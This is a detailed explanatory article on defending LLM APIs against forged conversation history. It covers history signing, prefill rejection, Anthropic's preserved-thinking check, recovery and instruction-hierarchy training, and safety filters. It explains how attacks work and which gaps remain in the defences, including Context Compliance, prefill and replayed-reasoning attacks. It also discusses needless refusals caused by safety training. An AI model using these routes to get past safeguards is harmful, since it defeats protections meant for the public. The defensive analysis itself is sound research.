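If the provider stores the history, the caller sends only the next message and can't rewrite the earlier ones. Microsoft warned that keeping every conversation for every user could be expensive and, in its blog post, suggested that providers keep a limited amount of each one.

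Anthropic's message threads have been in beta since 2 November 2026. Anthropic deletes a thread within an hour of its last use, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. This keeps storage small, but someone who returns to a conversation the next day presumably has to send the history again. Anthropic presents threads as a way to make requests smaller and replies start sooner, and doesn't mention forged history.

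The privacy objection to storing conversations matters less for Anthropic's most capable models, because the company already requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 unless it authorizes an exception.

A stored history prevents forgery only if the provider also refuses histories supplied by the caller, and both Anthropic and OpenAI still accept them. A company that builds a chat page on a stateless API can still protect it by keeping each conversation on its own server and accepting only the newest message from the visitor's browser.

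### Signing the history

With signatures, the caller keeps the conversation and the server needs to keep only a secret key. Microsoft calls this the more scalable option but doesn't specify a design. A simple one would use a keyed hash, a function that combines a text with a secret key to produce a short tag. Changing any character of the text gives an unrelated tag, and nobody without the key can work out the right one. (Microsoft's paper refers to digital signatures, which anyone can verify. A keyed hash is enough when the same company creates and checks the tags.)

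Suppose a dog owner asks a model whether dogs can eat apples, and it replies "Yes, in small amounts." The owner then asks about carrots, and the model replies that those are fine too. In the third turn, the owner asks how much to give the dog each day. Let uᵢ be the user's message in turn i, aᵢ the model's reply, and s the system prompt and tool definitions. The server returns a tag with each reply:

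t₁ = H(k; s, u₁, a₁)

t₂ = H(k; s, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂)

Here H is the keyed hash and k is the secret key. The server also has to record where each message starts and ends before it computes the hash. Otherwise someone could move words from a user's message into the model's reply without changing the tag.

The third request contains s, both exchanges with their tags, and the new question u₃. The server recomputes t₂ from the text it receives. If the result matches the t₂ in the request, the server runs the model and returns a₃ with a new tag, t₃. It doesn't need to check t₁ because t₂ also covers all the text that t₁ covers.

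Suppose the caller changes "apples" in the first question to "grapes", which are poisonous to dogs. The model would read a conversation in which it had approved grapes and the owner was asking for a daily amount. But the edited text no longer matches t₁ or t₂, and the caller can't calculate new tags without the key. The server can therefore reject the request, even though the caller didn't change either reply.

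If the server signed each reply separately, with t = H(k; a), it would miss this edit. "Yes, in small amounts" would have a valid tag wherever it appeared, so a caller could combine replies from many conversations into one that never happened. The caller could also get almost any harmless sentence signed by asking the model to repeat it, then leave that request out of the forged conversation. When the tag covers the whole conversation, the caller has to leave that request where the model can see it.

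| Change to the history | Each reply signed alone | Each reply signed with everything before it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a reply | Detected | Detected |
| Changing an earlier question | Missed | Detected |
| Inserting a genuine reply from another conversation | Missed | Detected |
| Deleting an exchange from the middle | Missed | Detected |
| Deleting the latest exchange | Missed | Missed |

Neither scheme detects the deletion of messages from the end of a conversation, because what remains is a genuine earlier stage of it. A jailbreaker can therefore go back one turn after a refusal and try a different wording, as often as they like, without the model seeing the refusals. The GRAF attack could still discard exchanges in which the model refused, but it could no longer remove warnings from the replies it keeps. A server that stores conversations has the same gap if it lets callers continue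 from any earlier reply.

The provider also has to decide what to do with assistant messages that have no tag. If it accepts them, a forger can leave the tags out, but if it rejects them, it also blocks legitimate uses such as worked examples. It could accept untagged messages and label them as written by the caller, but this would help only if the model had learned to treat such messages differently.

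### Rejecting prefills

Prefills are easier to block, because the server only has to check whether the request ends with an assistant message. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude models from the 4.6 generation on reject such requests. Anthropic states this rule in its developer documentation without giving a reason. Earlier Claude models accept a prefill only when their reasoning is off. Some of them will soon be unavailable, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has scheduled for retirement on 30 November 2026.

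Developers who used prefills to control the format of a reply need another method. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* recommends putting formatting instructions in the system prompt. Developers who need JSON can use structured output instead.

Rejecting prefills stops API callers from exploiting the weakness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5, but doesn't remove it. Callers can also still forge history by putting the forged reply earlier in the conversation and following it with a user message. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both reject prefills, but both gave harmful answers to some of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' forged dialogues.

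Anthropic doesn't let callers turn off reasoning or force a tool call on some recent models, including Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The *Claude Fable 5.1 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, explains that a forced tool call makes a model skip its reasoning and do its working-out in the tool's inputs. OpenRouter's explanation is about the quality of the results, but the restrictions may also help against jailbreaks, since gpt-oss-120b was much easier to attack with a prefill when the attacker made it skip its reasoning.

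### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning but not its ordinary replies. Each reasoning block has a signature field containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the caller sends the block back, the server decrypts this copy and puts the original reasoning into the model's input. Many Claude models return the block with its readable text empty by default, and the server ignores anything a caller writes there.

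AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, describes a check for two older sets of models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models. The check confirms that Claude generated a block of reasoning, but the guide mentions no check on the surrounding messages. This has the same weakness as signing each reply separately. Reasoning that the model wrote before approving apples would still count as genuine if an attacker moved it to follow a question about grapes.

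Anthropic introduced a stricter check, called preserved thinking, with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. When a caller returns a reasoning block, the server verifies that the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message are the same as when Claude produced the block. The check covers the contents of linked images and documents, so if the picture at a linked address changes, the reasoning blocks after the message with that link fail. Each block also records the one before it, so a caller can remove the oldest blocks but can't remove one from the middle and keep the later ones.

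By default, the server rejects a request that fails the check. A developer can instead tell it to drop the first failing block and all the reasoning after it, then answer without them. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. (Distillation means training one model on another's outputs.)

| Claude model | Released in 2026 | Accounts subject to the check | Other accounts can reuse its reasoning |
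|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | No, unless linked |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | No, unless linked |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | All | No, unless linked |

Starting with new accounts left a large gap. If an older account sends Fable 5.1 a block that doesn't match its conversation, the server can report the mismatch, but by default it still passes the block to the model unchanged. Resellers were another gap. OpenRouter at first told developers that the check didn't apply to requests sent through its service. It now says that enforcement depends on which provider handles the request, and that developers shouldn't rely on being able to edit the history.

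Anthropic says the limit on sharing between accounts keeps a leaked transcript from exposing private information in the reasoning and makes it harder for people to move collected transcripts to a new account after a ban. If another account sends the block, the server drops it and answers anyway.

Anthropic also limits which models can read each other's reasoning. On its own API, Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.2. The company says that restricting the movement of reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards is another measure against distillation.

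OpenAI also encrypts the reasoning that callers send back, and Google's Gemini API uses records called thought signatures. Encryption keeps a caller from reading the reasoning, but the caller may still be able to move it into a different conversation, depending on what else the server checks.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's main stated reason for preserved thinking is to prevent distillation without its permission. Encryption hides Claude's reasoning from the caller, but the server must decrypt it for Claude to use. According to Anthropic, a user could edit the conversation before a reasoning block and get Claude to print the reasoning. The company says that distillation often happens on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models can gain new capabilities without safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

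In its developer documentation, Anthropic gives a reason more closely related to jailbreaking, saying the check prevents people from taking reasoning that Claude produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, potentially adversarial set. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest why this could be dangerous. A passage in the style of a model's reasoning often got harmful requests approved, even when it was inside a user's message. A replayed block of reasoning would have the correct label as well as the correct style, so it might be more persuasive, but their experiments didn't test this.

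Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for the check's effect on distillation or jailbreaks, and Microsoft didn't test the remedies it proposed. A useful experiment would send the same attacks to one model with the check on and off. It would need to include both replayed reasoning and ordinary forged messages, because the check's rules mean it would probably affect the two very differently.

### What a valid reasoning block certifies

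Suppose the model in the dog conversation wrote reasoning r₁ before its first reply and r₂ before its second. The check on r₂ covers s, u₁, a₁ and u₂, but not a₂, which comes after it. Going by Anthropic's published rules, a caller could rewrite a₂ in the third request without invalidating either reasoning block. The keyed hash would detect this edit because t₂ includes a₂. The rules also allow a caller to add messages at the end of the conversation, such as an invented assistant reply followed by the user's answer.

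A caller can avoid the check by sending a history with no reasoning blocks. Recent Claude models skip reasoning on some simple requests, so a genuine history may also have none. In an older reasoning mode, the API required the last assistant turn to start with a reasoning block, but Anthropic dropped this requirement in the current mode. One fix Anthropic suggests for a failed request is to remove all the reasoning blocks, keep the text and tool calls, and send the request again.

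The check should therefore have no effect on the Context Compliance Attack or many-shot jailbreaking, which need only plain messages. It should work against someone who replays genuine reasoning after changing the instructions before it. Someone who leaves those instructions alone and adds new ones at the end would pass the check. Anthropic has a separate safeguard for one version of this, in which the new instructions ask the model to repeat its reasoning in the reply. Several recent Claude models may refuse such requests.

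A valid block shows that Claude produced the reasoning after exactly these instructions and messages, but not that Claude wrote the assistant messages among them. If a caller invents an assistant reply in the first request, the server ties Claude's next reasoning block to a history that includes that reply. The caller must then keep the reply unchanged for the block to remain valid.

Signed summaries have a similar limit. Since 14 September 2026, Anthropic's server has been able to condense a long conversation into a signed summary, which the caller sends in place of the original messages. The signature can show that the server produced the summary, but the server summarizes whatever messages the caller supplied, including any forged ones.

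### What developers have to change

Preserved thinking also affects programs that edit the conversation history for ordinary reasons. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits. These replacements either add information at the end of the conversation or let the server make the change, so the text before each reasoning block stays the same.

| Edit | Typical reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
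| Rewriting the system prompt for each request | To update the time, token budget or operating mode | Add a new system message when something changes |
| Adding a reminder and deleting it on the next request | To stop reminders from piling up | Add a system message that lasts for one turn |
| Changing the list of tools | To unlock a tool after the user logs in | List every tool at the start, then make each one available or unavailable as needed |
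| Summarizing or deleting old messages | To stay within the context window | Have the server summarize or clear them |
| Linking to a file that changes | To show the latest screenshot | Upload a fixed copy |

The one-turn reminder stays in the caller's list of messages after it expires, but the server no longer passes it to the model. This doesn't make the check fail, because the check compares what the caller sent, not what the server gave the model. The server can remove old tool results in the same way. Several of these replacements are still in beta.

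Anthropic expects that developers will most often need to change an existing application because it summarizes conversations itself. The program can still replace the whole conversation with one summary, because no old reasoning remains to check. A program that summarizes the old messages but keeps the recent ones word for word will fail the check, because Claude produced the recent reasoning after the longer, original history. The developer then has to remove that reasoning or use the server's summary. Anthropic says a single summary works about as well as more elaborate methods for most work, and that it trains Claude on long tasks this way.

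If a request fails, sending it again unchanged won't help. The developer can set the server to drop the affected reasoning, but has to repeat this setting for the rest of the session. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary fix, because the model may produce many more output tokens without its earlier reasoning. Developers can also use the setting to test their software before switching models, since the server can list each block it drops and why.

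Developers can save money by leaving the history unchanged, because input tokens for Fable 5.2 normally cost $8 per million but only $0.20 per million if the server has already processed and stored them. Reading a conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore costs 80 cents at the normal price and 2 cents if all of it is stored.

People who use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code or the Claude website, don't have to change anything, because those products manage the reasoning blocks themselves.

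### Planted text and open-weight models

A check on the history doesn't help against planted text that someone really sent, and preserved thinking can make such text harder to remove. If an agent reads a malicious page and the developer later deletes that page from the middle of the history, every later reasoning block fails the check. Anthropic says no rearrangement by the developer's program can avoid this. The developer can drop the later reasoning or have the server clear old tool results. Dropping the reasoning may be sensible anyway, because the model could have repeated the planted instruction there.

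Open-weight models are harder to protect, because whoever runs one can bypass any check outside the model. Microsoft suggests changing the model itself so that it rejects a history without a valid signature, but doesn't explain how the model's own replies would be signed. If the signing key is on the user's computer, the user can find it and sign forged replies. If a company keeps the key on its server, people can no longer use the model without relying on that company. Either way, the user could edit the parameters to disable the check, as people already do to remove refusals.

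A company that hosts an open-weight model can still check the histories its customers send, but a jailbreaker can download the same model and run it without the check.

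## Training models to resist planted context

Developers can also train the model to return to refusing after a harmful opening, to prioritize instructions from some roles over others, or to identify more reliably which text belongs to which role. This protection is in the model's parameters, so it remains wherever the model runs unless further training removes it.

### Recovering from a harmful opening

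Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They tried to extend its effect to later tokens by training models on examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal.

Each of these recovery examples combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The harmful answer stops after k tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, and the model learns to write the refusal from there. Half the time k is 0, so the example is an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100.

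Qi and colleagues retrained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless instructions x′ and the model's own earlier answers to them, y′. The training minimizes

L = −0.2 · E[log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] − 0.8 · E[log P(y′ | x′)]

The first term of the training objective rewards only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful words that come before it. The second term keeps the model's answers to harmless instructions from changing.

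| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Added text found by automated search, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Added text found by automated search, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

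The gains on the last four rows are notable because the training examples contained neither of the attacks in those rows. General ability fell slightly. On a test that compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, training lowered the share of wins from 51.8% to 49.5%.

#### Longer openings

All these prefills were shorter than the 100-token limit used in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer ones, taken from harmful answers that averaged over 3,500 tokens. After a 500-token prefill, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets. A version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61%. The training therefore still had a large effect at that length, but the model continued about half the harmful answers. (The researchers looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, so a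 model that changed the subject without one counted as a failure.)

Further training on ordinary, harmless instructions also quickly removed most of the protection. After only 50 steps, the Gemma model's refusal rate with 100-token prefills fell from 90% to 10%. A company that customized the model for its own business could lose the protection without intending to.

The evidence on whether recovery training causes needless refusals is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues write that it often made models reject harmless requests at double-digit rates, but their detailed results for Gemma don't show this. The retrained Gemma refused 12.8% of harmless questions containing alarming words, compared with 14.0% for the original, and the retrained model refused at most 2% on seven ordinary benchmarks. They report more needless refusals for the retrained Llama 2, so the effect may depend on the model.

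Their own defence needs no retraining. At intervals during a reply, the server inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant message and checks whether the model now refuses. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill, but with this method it refused over 95% even after 500 tokens. The model could apparently still recognize the harm, although its training hadn't taught it to stop partway through a reply.

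Newer training methods also give uneven protection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method designed for jailbreaks in the user's prompt and also tests it against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. The method reduced the prefills' average success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama 3 8B was still between 83.5% and 87.5%.

*ShallowDefend* tests a model that commits to a decision before it writes its reply. The researchers forced that decision to be a refusal, then inserted the beginning of a harmful answer after it. After training, Llama resisted short insertions well, but its resistance fell as the insertions got longer. Qwen3 gained little extra protection. The method assumes that the attacker controls only the user's messages, so it offers no guarantee against an API caller who can write the assistant's words.

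### Protecting refusals during later training

Qi and colleagues designed a separate training objective for companies that let customers retrain their models. Training on harmful data most changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, so the objective limits how far those probabilities can move.

Ordinary training pushes the model towards each token of an example answer. The constrained version multiplies the push at position t by a weight:

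wₜ = 2 / (1 + e^(−βₜΔₜ)), where Δₜ = log P_original(yₜ) − log P_new(yₜ)

At the start of training, the new model is identical to the original, so Δₜ is 0 and the weight is 1. The weight falls as the new model gives the example's token a higher probability than the original did, and a larger β makes it fall faster. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

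Suppose training has made a token ten times as probable as it was before. With β = 2, the weight is about 0.02, so training almost stops raising the token's probability. With β = 0.1, the weight is about 0.89, and training continues almost as usual.

After ordinary retraining on 100 harmful questions and answers, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests, compared with 4.6% when the constraint was applied. Retraining on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4% without the constraint and to 3.2% with it. The constraint slightly lowered the summaries' score, from 51.7 to 50.1. It reduced accuracy in mathematics more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, though Gemma 7B lost no accuracy on the same task.

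*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) develops the idea by protecting selected tokens that matter to refusals and leaving the others mostly free to change. Both methods work only if whoever retrains the model applies the constraint. A company can impose it on customers who use its own service, but someone who has downloaded the model can use the ordinary objective instead. The constraint also only preserves refusals the model already has, so it doesn't by itself make a shallowly trained model resist a prefill.

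### Ranking the roles

Recovery training does not change the roles in a conversation. Under the instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, a model learns which role to obey when instructions conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) ranks the roles, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and tool, and states the rule in terms of sets of acceptable replies.

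Let B₀ contain every possible reply, and let Cᵢ contain the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, starting with the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

If the system message requires English and the user asks for a single sentence, the model can only reply with one sentence in English. If a web page then contains an instruction to reply in French, no reply can follow all three instructions, so the model ignores the one on the page.

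Read literally, this rule doesn't cover hidden commands that are compatible with the user's request. For example, an agent could summarize a page as the user asked and also obey a hidden command to upload a file. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers such commands by giving tool messages no authority.

#### Training on conflicts

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions from different roles. In a typical task, a high-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as never revealing a password or always replying in JSON. A second model, without safety training, writes a lower-ranking message to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It can test several versions before choosing one. A short program, rather than another model, then checks the reply. As GPT-5-Mini improves, the second model has to find messages that are harder to resist.

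| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Resistance to OpenAI's own set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance to a public set of prompt injections | 88% | 91% |
| Accuracy on difficult science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of o1 | 71% | 66% |

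The last row shows a modest drop in the quality of ordinary conversation. A score for how much users like the model's style also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40.

Needless refusals were a larger risk, because a model can pass most password tasks by refusing whenever it sees a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusals of them as failures. Without these tasks, average resistance was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the helpfulness score in their safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

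OpenAI has since trained its larger models against automated attackers too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a score of 99.99% for resisting users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. Resistance to malicious instructions in outside content, such as web pages, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. These are per-query averages on OpenAI's own tests.

*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 37 model variants in which obeying the system over the user did not predict resistance to conflicting tool output. A model may also learn to distrust any conversation that uses a tool if every training example with tool text contains an attack. To counter this, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds harmless tool text to 70% of the preference examples whose conflict doesn't involve tools.

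*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains a model to treat a high-ranking instruction like a program function and lower-ranking text as its input. If the system asks for a translation and the user's text contains a command, the model should translate the command. This suits an application with one fixed task better than a general assistant, whose users are supposed to give it instructions.

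### Why a ranking doesn't settle who wrote a message

The Model Spec gives assistant messages no authority, the same as tool output. It also instructs the model not to let its own previous messages affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. A model that followed these rules perfectly would refuse a harmful request even if the history showed it agreeing to help.

Ranking messages by their labels does not show whether the model really agreed to something, because the caller chooses the labels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing methods also fix the set of labels during training. A trusted company database and an unknown web page may therefore have the same rank, because both arrive as tool output.

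OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about where the assistant ranks among message roles. According to *Position, Role or Label?*, the assistant ranks below users and above tools in the gpt-oss format guide. Guo and colleagues leave the assistant out of their ranking, so their training doesn't directly address forged assistant replies.

Many forged replies contain no instruction for the hierarchy to rank. In the Context Compliance Attack, the only instruction is the user's acceptance of a forged offer, which is correctly labelled as the user's. The hierarchy can still help if the model checks the accepted offer against a safety rule from a higher role, as it would a direct request. Experiments would need to test whether the forged offer makes that check fail, but neither *IH-Challenge* nor the Astra card's robustness results separate out this kind of attack.

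Training the model to disregard every message labelled as the assistant's would not work either, because in a long task those messages contain the earlier calculations, plans and promises to the user that the model needs to continue.

### Teaching a model to tell roles apart

A model can apply a ranking of roles only if it knows which role each piece of text belongs to. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, suspected that training against prompt injection often teaches models to recognize attacks and ignore the roles. Models can succeed this way because attacks appear only in the user's message in the usual training data.

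The researchers tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 trained on instruction-hierarchy data. Each system message limited the advice the model could give, and the user asked for something outside those limits. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to ignore the limits, either to the user's message or to the system message. The sentence should have no effect in the user's message, but the system message has the authority to lift its own limits. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. The original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, so the model was more sensitive to which role gave the instruction before the training.

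#### A controlled experiment

To study the problem without attacks in the training data, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. The system message always set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a new request. In one example, the task is to classify a text as a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is a question about what would happen if humans could live forever. The correct reply is "Hypothetical", with no discussion of immortality.

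They tested the model as a password checker, using attacks from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to trick a model. The table shows how often the model resisted these attacks.

| Attack | Original model | Harmless training | With role-swapped examples added | With a position gap instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, asking for a summary | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
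| Gandalf, asking to ignore instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extracting the system prompt | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Tensor Trust, forcing access | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

Wang and colleagues found that the model was using two shortcuts, although its large improvement from harmless training had suggested that it had learned the roles. One shortcut was to identify roles by the type of task. Grammar checking resembled the system tasks in the training data, so the model obeyed a request for it even from the user. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data gave much better results.

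The retrained model then relied on how close an instruction was to the beginning of the text. When the researchers put a few general sentences, such as a reminder to be truthful, before the password task, the model's success in one test fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less damage after the task. To rule out the sentences' meaning as the cause, the researchers used empty filler, then changed only the model's record of the task's position. Resistance fell in both cases. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' role probes, which classed unlabelled text at the start of the context as system text.

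#### Changing the position numbers

A model receives each token with a position number. Wang and colleagues propose leaving a gap in these numbers between the system's text and the user's. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets k + 1 + d instead of k + 1, where d is 256 or 512. The numbers within each message still rise by one, so the model can read the words in order. The gap is meant to clearly distinguish every user token from every system token, instead of relying on a few markers at the boundary.

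On the original training data, the gap raised Llama's resistance to prompt extraction from 33% to 62%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 70% to 92%. It barely helped Llama against attempts to force access and made the summary attack slightly more successful. Adding swapped examples helped Llama more than the gap did on these tests. But the gap also reduced the model's reliance on the beginning of the text when combined with the swapped examples, while strengthening the ordinary markers had little effect. Accuracy on legitimate password checks fell only from 98% to 96% or 97%.

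#### Marking every token

Another design adds the role to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model:

input = E(token) + R(role)

E is the usual embedding and R is a second list of numbers that the model learns for each role, so the same word is represented differently in a system message and a user message. According to Wang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and reported strong results on standard attacks. Those tests don't show whether the model learned the roles or learned to recognize attacks, and Wang and colleagues suggest their own experiment as a way to find out.

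Both designs should help against forged turns inside ordinary text. A website user can imitate the markers between turns, but the server would still give every word the user's position gap or embedding. One possible difficulty is that the models Ye and colleagues tested often followed a text's style over its label, a tendency that training would have to reverse.

Neither design identifies a forged message in the assistant's field, because the server would mark it as the assistant's. A provider that signs its replies could mark unsigned ones differently, so the model could learn to rely on them less. Wang and colleagues tested only system and user text, so their results don't show how well this would work.

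### Memorized attacks or general resistance

The GPT-3.5 result is the clearest evidence for memorization, since the trained model reacted to a suspicious sentence almost regardless of its role. Anil and colleagues' training against many-shot jailbreaking also failed to generalize, because a longer prompt could still overcome it. Zhang and colleagues report that *AutoDAN*, which rewrites the user's prompt, succeeded on 94% of requests to Gemma 2 9B with recovery training and 92% without it.

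*IH-Challenge* provides the best evidence on the other side. Its training tasks were simple enough for a program to grade, but the model also improved on conversations that needed judgement, including safety questions. It resisted kinds of attack that weren't in its training, such as a fake system message that hands authority to the attacker. Guo and colleagues also changed some high-ranking instructions to remove the conflict, for instance by stating that a password wasn't secret. On their own tasks, the trained model complied in nearly all of these cases, so it hadn't merely learned to refuse when it saw a password. On similar tasks from Tensor Trust, its score barely changed, from 91% to 90%.

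These results show that the model does more than recognize the exact attacks it has seen, but they don't establish that it distinguishes roles. It could have learned what manipulation generally looks like, which would help it resist new attacks but not a forged message that looks innocent. Moving the same sentence between roles, as Wang and colleagues did, would test this directly on current models.

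Researchers can at least make memorization harder. *INSEP* (2026) trains refusals against 86 reply openings, chosen at random for each harmful prompt, and tests with a separate set. OpenAI similarly generated half the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker it hadn't used for training. The model refused at high rates on these tests and did better than earlier models against separate attackers that adapted over several turns.

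### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker changes the prompt after a refusal. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after the training. Those who succeeded at a given task shared a bounty, usually $510. Participants broke the original model's rules in 36.2% of their assigned tasks and the trained model's rules in 11.7%, even though they made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

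They also trained a version of GPT-5, with its safety training removed, to attack the finished model. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose steadily during training. The defending model stayed fixed, which is realistic for the period between a model's release and its next update.

OpenAI's figures for Astra show a similar difference between single and repeated attempts. Astra's average failure rate on OpenAI's test of outside content was 0.21%. If an attack had that chance of success, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from Gray Swan's public contests earlier in 2026, so people hadn't refined them against Astra.

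## Filters and account enforcement around the model

A provider can also use filters, which are classifiers that run alongside the model, to stop a harmful answer after the model has accepted a forged history. An input filter checks what the caller sends, and an output filter checks what the model writes. The provider can restrict or ban accounts that keep triggering the filters.

### One forged request and two filters

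When a caller uses the Context Compliance Attack to seek weapon instructions, the conversation could end with a forged assistant message offering them and a one-word acceptance from the user.

An input filter that reads only the newest message finds just the word "yes" and lets the request through. If it reads the whole conversation, it also finds the forged offer, which describes what the attacker wants. The filter doesn't have to work out who wrote the offer, because a conversation that leads to weapon instructions is a reason to block the request either way.

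If the input filter misses the request, the model may write the weapon instructions. An output filter that reads only the reply can still catch them, and the forged history can't influence it because that history isn't part of its input. The same filter can therefore help against many-shot jailbreaking, prompts that imitate an API, and prefills, although with a prefill it should also read the opening the caller supplied.

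Some real filters read only the newest message. According to the documentation for an older version of Microsoft's Foundry, a service for running models on the company's Azure cloud, the safety system checks "the latest 'user' content" by default. In the example above, that content is the user's "yes". *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report for the widely used website-building program Drupal, describes two filters that receive the full chat history but check only the final message.

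Azure customers can add Prompt Shields, a detector for prompt attacks. Microsoft lists invented conversation turns inside a single user message as one of its attack classes. That description doesn't cover a forged reply that an API caller sends as a separate assistant message.

### Microsoft's claim about Azure

Microsoft wrote in its blog post on the Context Compliance Attack that input and output filters such as Azure's "can help mitigate" it, but the company published no measurements to support this. Its paper on the attack recommends only stored or signed histories.

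The claim is plausible for the output filter, but the protection depends on the customer's settings. Customers choose how severe content must be before the filter flags it, and whether the filter blocks flagged content or only labels it. Microsoft's documentation describes the low setting as the least restrictive, although it flags the most content. The filter's four content categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's test of the attack also included fraud, drugs and malicious software, which don't clearly belong in any of them.

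The checks on an agent's tool calls and tool results are still in preview, and the agent's filter settings completely replace those of the model it uses. If a developer gives an agent custom settings without these checks, text planted in a web page reaches the model unfiltered.

The closest measurement in the research on forged history is of a different filter, Llama Guard 3. Hao and colleagues had it read both the prompt and its history, and most of their attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded.

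### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published much more evidence about its own filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input filter and an output filter to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The training starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemistry, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers that cover the list, and another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by applying known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, including ones with long contexts and several turns. Harmless text from contractors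 helps reduce false alarms. The company can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples.

The output filter works while the model is still writing. After each token it estimates

P(whole reply is harmful | t₁, …, tₙ)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens so far. If the estimate passes a threshold, the server stops the reply. The server can't take back words it has already sent, so the filter has to react early.

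Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. They argue that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many separate steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a strategy that answered ten test questions. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted a strategy that answered all ten with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and nobody got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to that model's. Some individual requests did produce harmful information.

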